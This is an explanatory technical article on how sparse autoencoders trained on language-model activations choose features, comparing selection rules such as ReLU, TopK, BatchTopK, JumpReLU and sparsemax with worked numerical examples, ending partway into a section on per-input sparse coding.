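# How Sparse Autoencoders Select Features, and How the Training Objective Shapes the Choice

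## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it means to select a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Its input is the vector of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). Its output approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list, which may contain thousands or millions. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, treat these directions as candidates for the concepts that the larger network uses.

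The input vector is an *activation*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) decomposes activations of 512 numbers from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In the one-layer language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

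### Concepts as directions that add up

The alternative is to assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the network represents several concepts at once by adding their directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols,

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j\, g_j ,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $g_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $a_j$ measures how strongly that concept is present. For most concepts on most inputs, $a_j$ is zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A direction $g_j$ that the network itself uses is a *true feature*.

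The additive part of the assumption can be tested directly. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. Over ten such examples, the match was statistically significant inside the network and absent in the raw pixels. This is a small test, and the paper also notes that plain addition cannot record which colour goes with which shape. The sum for "a blue triangle and a red square" equals the sum for "a blue square and a red triangle", so that information has to be stored elsewhere.

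Some concepts may not be single directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues in which days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in two-dimensional subspaces. Researchers still dispute whether such a circle is one curved feature or the result of several correlated one-dimensional features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) holds that sparse methods can still find local structure in these cases. An autoencoder will return a reconstruction either way, so a good reconstruction does not confirm that each concept is a single direction.

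### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, an activation of 512 numbers could represent at most 512 concepts. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If concepts' directions can overlap slightly, a network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

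Elhage and colleagues showed that a tiny network with five features and two dimensions represented more of the features as they became sparser. When the features were dense, meaning nonzero on most inputs, the trained network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

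Overlapping directions interfere, so a reading along one also picks up its neighbours. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which a network stores two features in one number. Each feature $f_1, f_2$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. The readout is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is exact unless both features are on, when they cancel and $h = 0$. The readout recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when $p$ is 0.01. The best purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. The extra capacity therefore depends on rare features and a nonlinear readout, and a sparse autoencoder relies on both.

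Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results from toy models carry over to real networks. Superposition in language models is still an inference, though most researchers who work with sparse autoencoders take it for granted.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The autoencoder consists of two maps:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

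The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned baseline that the encoder subtracts from the activation and the decoder adds back. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each *latent*, a single unit of the autoencoder. A latent's pre-activation is the dot product of its row with $x - b_{\text{dec}}$, plus its entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the pre-activations to zero. In the simplest design it is ReLU; other designs keep only the largest values, or those above a threshold. The result is the *code* $z$, which has one number per latent. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the set of columns is the *dictionary*.

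The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

A simple example of the two maps uses three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, as both the encoder rows and the decoder columns, with ReLU and no biases.

- If only the first feature is on, with value 1, the pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative cross-talk, and the reconstruction is exact.
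- If the first two features are both on with value 1, the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right latents fire, at half the right strength.
- If all three are on equally, the directions cancel. The activation is zero, and no method could tell this input from an empty one.

A latent's encoder row and decoder column need not match. Cunningham and colleagues forced them to be equal, partly to save memory. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, let them differ and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). In his explanation, the encoder row has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder column should approximate the feature's direction regardless of which other features are nearby.

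Training adjusts all of these weights to lower a loss of the general form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(z)$ is a sparsity term that grows as the latents become more active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The classic choice is the L1 penalty, $S(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$. Designs in which $\sigma$ fixes the number of active latents don't need the sparsity term. Many recipes add another term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing.

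Doubling the length of a decoder column and halving the latent's value leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty on that latent. Repeating this rescaling enough times would bring the penalty close to zero without making any latent inactive. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues hold the decoder columns at unit length. A latent's value is then also the length of its contribution to the reconstruction, so values are comparable across latents.

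This loss has no term for concepts or for the larger network's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues count leaving out the network's behaviour as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the network's output can then serve as an independent check. But it also means that any match between latents and true features must be a by-product of accurate, sparse reconstruction.

### The problem that the autoencoder approximates

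The loss stands in for an older problem, known as sparse coding or sparse dictionary learning. Given many activations $x^{(i)}$, find a dictionary $D$ and a code $z^{(i)}$ for each activation that together solve

$$\min_{D,\; z^{(1)}, z^{(2)}, \dots} \; \sum_i \Big( \|x^{(i)} - D z^{(i)}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z^{(i)}\|_1 \Big) \quad \text{with every column of } D \text{ at unit length.}$$

Ideally, the penalty would count the nonzero entries of each code, but the L1 norm is a more tractable substitute. Klindt and colleagues alternate between two steps. They hold the dictionary fixed and find the best code for every activation, then hold the codes fixed and improve the dictionary.

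Finding the codes is hard even with a perfect dictionary. With 512 measurements and 4,096 unknowns, infinitely many codes can reproduce the same activation, and only requiring sparsity narrows them down. Compressed sensing theory gives conditions under which a sparse code can be recovered. If at most $K$ of $N$ features are active, a number of dimensions proportional to $K \log(N/K)$ is enough. However, that guarantee assumes a known dictionary, and finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

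A sparse autoencoder computes the code in one pass through its encoder instead of searching for it. Gradient descent trains the encoder and decoder together, so a single training run approximates both halves of the problem. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic solvers before choosing this method, partly because they wanted to train on 8 billion activations. They also worried that a strong solver might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, since the model's layers, like the encoder, consist of linear maps and simple nonlinearities. This argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues say it has yet to be tested empirically. A drawback of using a single encoder pass is that it can miss the best code.

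Even the ideal solution may not consist of the true features. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments and theory in which L1-penalised reconstruction recovers the features that generated the data. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, citing an analysis by Cui and colleagues which finds that this recovery happens only within a narrow range of sparsity.

### Two senses of selection

"Selecting a feature" can refer to two events. Training determines which directions the dictionary contains. When the trained autoencoder later encodes an activation, the encoder and $\sigma$ determine which latents are nonzero. This set is the *support* of the code, and it changes from token to token. A true feature can therefore be missed either because the dictionary has no vector for it or because its latent stays at zero on an input where the feature is present.

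Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic-script latent that illustrates how the support works. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, so the latent appears specific to the script. In a random sample, however, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another Arabic-script latent fired on each of those instances. The dictionary contains several latents for the script, and its tokens are divided among them.

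In a case study reported by Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues compared how two training objectives affected the dictionary an autoencoder learned from a language model. An autoencoder trained to minimise reconstruction error had 593 latents in a cluster around one high-variance direction. One trained to preserve the model's outputs and later activations had only two. Past the first token, replacing that direction's value with one from another input barely changed the model's output. Squared error rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing high-variance directions, even when the model makes little use of them.

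The support and the dictionary also affect each other during training. A latent that never fires has little chance to learn and may stay inactive permanently. Shi and colleagues cite results by Gao and colleagues in which up to 90% of latents in very wide dictionaries became inactive when the researchers took no countermeasures. Two runs on the same data can also end with different dictionaries because their random starting weights differ.

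This matters to anyone who treats latents as the concepts a model uses. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good decomposition would let people monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour by editing feature values, and see which properties of the input the network relies on. A monitor that tracked only the main Arabic latent would miss "al-". Editing a latent whose direction blends two concepts would change both. A list of the model's concepts taken from the dictionary will contain whatever the training objective favoured, including blends and duplicates.

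### What the standard measures show

Two numbers accompany almost every sparse autoencoder. *L0* is the average number of latents in the support. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2} ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over inputs. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction; 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. L0 is a count, with no information about which latents fired. Explained variance measures their combined output, and different sets of directions can produce nearly the same sum.

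Older papers use "feature" both for a unit of the autoencoder and for the thing it is supposed to capture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso usefully separate the two by calling the unit a "latent". The Gemma Scope paper, which describes a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that a total of 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features.

Researchers can measure how many true features a sparse autoencoder recovers when they use synthetic data, because they choose the features themselves, but they have no such list for a real language model. In these synthetic tests, an autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its input while recovering few of the true features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each dictionary had 3,200 latents,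 so every feature could in principle have had its own latent. When all features fired equally often, autoencoders with two common selection rules, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features fired much more often than others, explained variance rose to 71% and the share of matched directions rose to between 7 and 9%, with almost all the matches among the most frequent features.

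These conditions are artificial, and Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their independent random directions leave out the correlations and hierarchies expected among real concepts. Autoencoders also did not fail in every case. When firing rates were equal, an autoencoder using the TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

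## How the active latents are picked for each input

The function $\sigma$, which sets most pre-activations to zero, has four common versions: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. All four keep high pre-activations and remove low ones, but they use different cutoffs, so the same encoder can produce a different set of active latents under each.

Suppose an autoencoder has five latents, and its encoder has computed these pre-activations for two inputs:

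| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

One latent dominates on A, while three have fairly similar values on B. Below, $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$ and $z_i$ is its value after selection.

### ReLU

ReLU compares each pre-activation with zero:

$$z_i = \max(\pi_i, 0).$$

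It keeps four latents on A and four on B, including the 0.1. Some of these weak values are probably false positives caused by interference between overlapping directions.

The encoder can remove weak values by lowering its biases, but *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that this also shrinks the values that remain. If every bias in the example falls by 0.5, only latent 1 remains active on A, and its value drops from 3.0 to 2.5. Latents 1 to 3 remain active on B, with their values reduced to 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. Under ReLU, the same bias affects both whether a latent fires and how strongly. ReLU autoencoders also need a penalty during training, usually L1, to keep the number of active latents low. The other three rules leave the surviving values unchanged.

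### TopK

TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every input:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest on this input,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, TopK keeps 3.0 and 0.4 on input A, and 1.5 and 1.2 on input B. It keeps the 0.4 because only one activation on A is larger. The 0.9 on B is more than twice as large as the 0.4, but TopK sets it to zero because it ranks third.

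*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014), first posted in 2013, introduced the TopK rule and used it on small images of handwritten digits and toys. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), first posted in 2024, brought it to language models and trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. TopK needs no sparsity penalty because the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. The code from Gao and colleagues also applies a ReLU in case fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive, but this makes almost no difference in practice.

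Makhzani and Frey proved that the $k$ largest pre-activations are the right ones under certain conditions. Suppose that an input is an exact sum of $k$ dictionary vectors with positive weights, the largest being $z_{\max}$ and the smallest $z_{\min}$. The encoder uses the same unit vectors as the decoder. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two dictionary vectors. Overlap with the other vectors can then change any pre-activation by at most $k\mu z_{\max}$. A latent that belongs in the sum scores at least $z_{\min} - k\mu z_{\max}$, and one that does not belong scores at most $k\mu z_{\max}$. TopK therefore finds the correct support whenever

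$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}} .$$

With 32 equally strong features, this requires every pair of dictionary vectors to have a cosine similarity of at most 1/64. That is a strict condition for a dictionary with many more vectors than dimensions. TopK may still choose well when the condition fails, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed $k$ is also a limitation, because a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the two latents that fired most often tracked a token's position in the text. One was stronger later in the text and fired on about 40% of tokens, while the other was stronger earlier and fired on about 35%. Gao and colleagues suspect that, as a side effect, TopK removed these latents' lower values and so made both fire less often.

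### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the rule keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations, wherever they occur:

$$z_i^{(b)} = \begin{cases} \pi_i^{(b)} & \text{if } \pi_i^{(b)} \text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest in the batch,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $b$ indexes the inputs. Two inputs with $k = 2$ allow four values in total. The four largest are 3.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, so A keeps one latent and B keeps three.

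In one of the autoencoders that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were start-of-text tokens, which carry little information. TopK would still have used $k$ latents for each of them.

During training, however, which latents are active for an input depends on the other inputs in its batch. Suppose A shares a batch with an input whose pre-activations are 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The four largest values in the batch are now 3.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first three belong to A, so A keeps three latents instead of one.

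Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training. They run a number of batches, record the smallest positive value that survives in each, and average these minimums:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{\, z_i^{(b)}(X) : z_i^{(b)}(X) > 0 \,\}\big],$$

where $X$ is a batch. From then on, a latent is active if its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$. For the batch of A and B, the smallest surviving value is 0.9. If the average over many batches were 0.8, A would still keep one latent and B three. An input whose highest pre-activation was 0.7 would have no active latents at all.

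The fixed threshold no longer guarantees an average of $k$ active latents. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK autoencoders to compare with their own method. With $k = 80$ on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the average in evaluation was 75.6. With $k = 140$ on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, it was 152.8. They trained the CLIP autoencoders on one image collection and evaluated them on another, which may explain part of the excess.

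Makhzani and Frey had earlier tried a different rule after training, and found that their classifiers did slightly better when the encoder kept somewhat more than $k$ units at test time.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, which the autoencoder learns during training:

$$z_i = \pi_i\, H(\pi_i - \theta_i),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Suppose the thresholds of the five latents are 1.0, 0.35, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.5. On A, 3.0 and 0.4 exceed their thresholds, so two latents are active. On B, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2 do so, and four are active. Latent 4 fires on B with a value of only 0.2, whereas latent 3 stays at zero on A with 0.3, because its threshold is higher.

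With JumpReLU, a latent's activation doesn't depend on the other latents or on other inputs. JumpReLU therefore takes less compute than TopK, which has to partially sort the pre-activations.

A tiny change in a threshold $\theta_i$ usually doesn't switch the latent on or off for any input, so the ordinary gradient for the threshold is zero. To learn the thresholds, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the *average* loss would change, using only inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold (0.001 wide on normalised activations). Raising the threshold would switch the latent off on these inputs, which lowers the sparsity penalty but may worsen the reconstruction.

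Under this rule, L0 depends on the weight of the penalty, so the researcher cannot set it directly and may need several training runs to reach a chosen value.

### What each rule compares

The results for the example are as follows, with $k = 2$ for the two TopK rules and 0.8 as the fixed threshold:

| Rule | What it compares a pre-activation with | Active on A | Active on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Zero | 4 | 4 |
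| TopK | Other latents on the same input | 2 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, in training | All latents on all inputs in the batch | 1 | 3 |
| BatchTopK, after training | One threshold shared by all latents | 1 | 3 |
| JumpReLU | The latent's own threshold | 2 | 4 |

All of these rules can be described as thresholds. Gao and colleagues note that TopK without an encoder bias is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly $k$ latents pass. In the example, this threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.4 for A and between 0.9 and 1.2 for B.

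TopK and BatchTopK rank latents against each other, which assumes that a larger value contributes more to the reconstruction. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) calls this the monotonic importance heuristic. It is reasonable when the decoder columns have unit length, which makes values comparable across latents. But if two latents have nearly the same direction, both may rank highly even though the second adds little to the first. A small value may also matter a lot in some contexts. JumpReLU makes a weaker assumption, because it still treats low values as unimportant but the threshold for "low" can differ between latents.

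On language models, researchers have mostly compared the rules by reconstruction error at equal L0. Gao and colleagues found that TopK had lower error than ReLU, and that the gap grew with the width of the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower error than TopK and JumpReLU on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. But when they replaced Gemma's activations with the reconstructions, BatchTopK harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the smallest $k$ they tried, 16.

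Each of these comparisons comes from the researchers who proposed or adapted the winning method, and the differences between the newer rules are small. A rule can also have lower error without choosing the correct latents. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered far more of the true features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU when all features fired equally often.

### Why unused latents stop learning

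The selection rule also determines which latents learn from an input. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. Let $d_i$ be the decoder column of latent $i$ and $w_i$ its encoder row. For a latent that the rule keeps, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\, z_i\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{\text{dec}}).$$

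Gradient descent therefore moves the decoder column toward the missing part, and changes the encoder row so the latent fires more strongly on similar inputs if that would reduce the error. For a latent that the rule sets to zero, both gradients are zero. Under TopK, input B therefore contributes nothing to latent 3's update, even if including its value of 0.9 would have improved the reconstruction.

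This gives an early advantage to latents that happen to start with useful directions. They fire, improve and fire more often, while others rarely receive an update. Makhzani and Frey saw this with small values of $k$. In the first few passes through the data, the network assigned individual units to groups of similar images, as a clustering algorithm would. Later training strengthened those units and left the others unused. To prevent this, they started with $k = 100$, so that every unit had a good chance of being active, and gradually reduced it to 15 over the first half of training.

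Latents that have stopped firing are called dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Their figure of up to 90% inactive latents comes from an autoencoder with about two million latents trained on GPT-2 small. They also cite an autoencoder by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were still alive. Dead latents waste computation, worsen the reconstruction, and make the dictionary much smaller in practice than its stated width.

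One older remedy is to give dead latents new starting weights at intervals during training. Gao and colleagues instead add a second loss term, called AuxK. It works in four steps:

1. The autoencoder reconstructs the activation in the usual way, leaving the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
2. Among the dead latents only, it selects those with the $k_{\text{aux}}$ largest pre-activations. A typical value of $k_{\text{aux}}$ is 512.
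3. The decoder uses these latents to compute $\hat{e}$, an approximation of the error.
4. Training minimises $\mathcal{L} + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$, where $\alpha$ is typically 1/32.

The dead latents now receive a gradient that moves them toward whatever the active latents fail to reconstruct. A dead latent comes back into use once its pre-activation is high enough for the ordinary TopK rule to select it. The extra term adds only about 10% to training compute, because both reconstructions share the same encoder pass.

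Gao and colleagues used AuxK and also initialized each encoder row in the same direction as its matching decoder column. With both, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. Based on their tests, they attribute the improvement mostly to the combination.

AuxK also influences which features the dictionary contains. A latent for a concept that appears less than once in 10 million tokens will often count as dead, even if it represents that concept well. AuxK will then train it to reconstruct the remaining error. Gao and colleagues say this frequency is in some sense a minimum for their latents, though the small weight on AuxK may allow rarer ones to survive.

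A latent can be alive but fire so rarely that it hardly learns, and AuxK doesn't help it until it counts as dead. Ayonrinde calls such latents "dying" and extends AuxK to cover them. The extended loss applies to a latent if it is among the 25% that fire least often and fires less than 60% as often as a fitted curve predicts for its rank.

### Choosing inputs for each latent

Selection can also be seen as allocating a limited number of matches between inputs and latents. Ayonrinde arranges the pre-activations of a batch in a grid, with one row per input and one column per latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries in each row. *Mutual Choice* keeps the largest entries anywhere in the grid, which is essentially the same as BatchTopK. *Feature Choice* keeps a set number of entries in each column, so every latent fires on the inputs where its pre-activation is highest.

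If each latent is allowed one input in the example, latent 1 goes to A and latents 2, 3 and 4 go to B. Latent 5 would also go to B, where its pre-activation is only −0.1. Every latent is matched to an input in every batch, however poor the best match is, so none can stay unused for long. Because the method itself prevents dead latents, their absence is not evidence that each latent has found a real feature.

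Real concepts are unlikely to be equally common, so Ayonrinde varies the number of inputs each latent receives. In autoencoders released by Gao and colleagues, the firing rates roughly followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few latents fire often and most fire rarely. Feature Choice copies this pattern by giving the latent at rank $i$ a number of inputs proportional to $1/(i + \beta)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ near 1 and $\beta$ near 6.8 for GPT-2 small (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the weight on AuxK). The reconstruction preserved over 10% more of the model's performance with the Zipf pattern than with equal shares.

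On GPT-2 small, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice both preserved more of the model's performance than TopK at the same sparsity. Feature Choice had no dead latents, but with about 6,000 latents, Ayonrinde's figures also show 0.0% for TopK with AuxK, so Feature Choice could not improve on it at that size. Ayonrinde also reports 0% dead latents for Feature Choice at 16 and 34 million latents, compared with 7% for TopK at 16 million. But the paper describes experiments only up to 32 times the width of GPT-2 small's activations, or about 25,000 latents, so the claim about very large dictionaries needs better support.

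### Restricting which latents can compete

BatchTopK ranks all latents by strength, so latents that fire rarely but very strongly can displace weaker ones that fire more regularly. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "activation lottery". Its method, Sampled-SAE, scores each latent over the whole batch, keeps the $k \times \ell$ latents with the highest scores, and applies BatchTopK to those. A small $\ell$ forces all inputs in a batch to share a few latents, while an $\ell$ large enough to keep every latent gives ordinary BatchTopK.

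One of the scores is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of a latent's squared pre-activations. With $k = 2$ and $\ell = 1$, the pool for the example contains latents 1 and 2. The values kept are then 3.0 and 0.4 on A, and 1.5 and 1.2 on B. Latent 3 is not in the pool, so the 0.4 on A is kept instead of latent 3's 0.9 on B.

Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on one layer of Pythia-160M, a larger relative of Pythia-70M. They trained simple classifiers to detect known concepts, such as sentiment, from a few latents. With five latents per concept, accuracy was 0.851 for Sampled-SAE using the L2 norm and 0.802 for BatchTopK. With ten, BatchTopK was more accurate, at 0.876 compared with 0.856 for Sampled-SAE. Sampled-SAE also left 4.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.5% for BatchTopK, and its latents varied more between runs that started from different random weights. It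 did reduce absorption, a failure in which a latent for a broad concept doesn't activate when a more specific one does.

Why the method helped is unclear. Oozeer and colleagues argue that the L2 norm favours steady latents over rare, strong ones, but their example shows the opposite. They say that a latent that fires at 10 on half of the inputs scores higher than one that fires at 100 on 5% of them, but its average squared value is 50, compared with 500 for the other. The smaller pool does not explain the gain by itself either, since a random pool of similar size reached an accuracy of only 0.780 with five latents.

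They also made synthetic data with rare and common features of different strengths, which could have tested the explanation. BatchTopK reconstructed this data almost perfectly, but Sampled-SAE did not train well on it, so they did not measure which true features each method recovered.

### Predicting how many latents an input needs

BatchTopK gives more latents to inputs with many high pre-activations. Stępień and colleagues object that several high values may be redundant or noisy, and so do not necessarily mean that an input contains many concepts. SoftSAE instead trains a small additional network to predict the number of latents for each input:

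$$\hat{k} = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{MLP}(x)\big) \cdot k_{\max}.$$

MLP is the additional network, which has one hidden layer, and $k_{\max}$ is an upper limit. Choosing a whole number of latents would block the gradient, so during most of training SoftSAE multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to $\hat{k}$. A penalty discourages the average $\hat{k}$ from exceeding a target. At inference, SoftSAE rounds $\hat{k}$ and keeps that many latents with ordinary TopK.

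With soft weights, the autoencoder could avoid the intended limit by storing information in latents with tiny but nonzero weights. To prevent this, Stępień and colleagues freeze the predictor and switch to ordinary TopK for the last part of training.

On CLIP embeddings, the predicted numbers mostly matched intuition. The predictor assigned few latents to pictures of a single bird on a plain background and many to pictures with text or several objects. But it also reacted to image artefacts. Covering part of a picture with a black rectangle lowered $\hat{k}$ less than blurring the picture or filling the area in naturally, perhaps because the predictor treated the rectangle's sharp edges as content.

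On Gemma 2 2B, with a target of 80 latents, SoftSAE had an absorption score of 0.093, where lower is better, compared with 0.159 for TopK and 0.116 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, did much better, at 0.015. SoftSAE explained 87.4% of the variance, slightly less than the 88.2% of both TopK and BatchTopK. With a target of 20 latents, SoftSAE's absorption score was worse than TopK's, at 0.299 compared with 0.255. SoftSAE took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for the other methods.

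### Sparsemax

Another approach needs neither a chosen $k$ nor a sparsity penalty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, use sparsemax, a function that subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$z_i = \max(\pi_i - \tau, 0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i z_i = 1.$$

Each input has its own threshold, $\tau$. For A, $\tau$ is 2.0, and only latent 1 remains, with a value of 1. For B, $\tau$ is about 0.87, and three latents remain, with values of about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03. The same latents are active as under BatchTopK, but each input's selection doesn't depend on the other inputs.

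Wang and colleagues interpret the number of surviving latents as a measure of the input's complexity. The formula shows that this number also depends on the scale of the scores. If B's pre-activations all double, their relative sizes stay the same, but only two latents survive. Training can adjust the scale, so the autoencoder learns the average number of latents to use instead of having it set by hand.

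On GPT-2 small activations from a large web-text dataset, sparsemax had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.005 with 3,072 latents, compared with 0.014 for both TopK and BatchTopK. With 24,576 latents, the errors were 0.039 for sparsemax, 0.055 for TopK and 0.060 for BatchTopK. All three did worse with the larger dictionary, which is odd because a wider one can normally reconstruct at least as well. Some of the runs may have been poorly trained.

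The gain may have causes other than sparsemax. Wang and colleagues replaced the usual encoder and decoder with an attention mechanism that uses the same concept vectors for encoding and decoding. Keeping more latents can also lower the error under any selection rule. Isolating the effect of sparsemax would require comparing it with TopK in the same architecture at the same L0.

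## How far the encoder's choice falls short of the best sparse code

All the selection rules above use scores that the encoder computes separately for each latent. Two latents with similar directions can therefore both score highly and displace a lower-scoring latent that points in a different direction.

Three decoder vectors in a plane are enough to produce this failure:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.96, 0.28), \qquad d_3 = (0, 1).$$

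The first two are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Suppose the encoder rows equal the decoder vectors and there are no biases. The activation contains feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 3 at strength 0.5:

$$x = d_1 + 0.5\, d_3 = (1, 0.5).$$

The pre-activations are 1.00, 1.10 and 0.50. Latent 2 has the highest although its feature is absent, because $d_2$ overlaps with both features that are present. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps latents 1 and 2, and the reconstruction is (2.06, 0.31). Its horizontal part is about twice as large as the input's because both latents contribute to it, and much of the vertical part is missing. The squared error is 1.15, only slightly better than the 1.25 from a reconstruction of zero.

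Better values for the same two latents would not correct the encoder's choice of latents. If values cannot be negative, the error is lowest when latent 1 is set to zero and latent 2 stays at 1.10. The error is then 0.04, and the code uses only one of its two allowed latents.

Training can also move an encoder row away from its decoder vector, but this only partly helps. For latent 1 to give $d_2$ a score of zero, its row would have to be a positive multiple of (0.28, −0.96). Its score on $x$ would be negative, so latent 1 would not activate on an input that contains its feature. No row in the plane can give both $d_2$ and $d_3$ a score of zero and still respond to $d_1$.

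### Solving for each input separately

The alternative is to keep the dictionary fixed and search for the best code for each input. FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, does this for the L1-penalised problem. Without the momentum term that makes it fast, and with values restricted to be non-negative, each iteration is

$$z \leftarrow \max\big(z + \eta\, D^\top (x - Dz) - \eta\lambda,\; 0\big),$$

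where $D$ is the dictionary, $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

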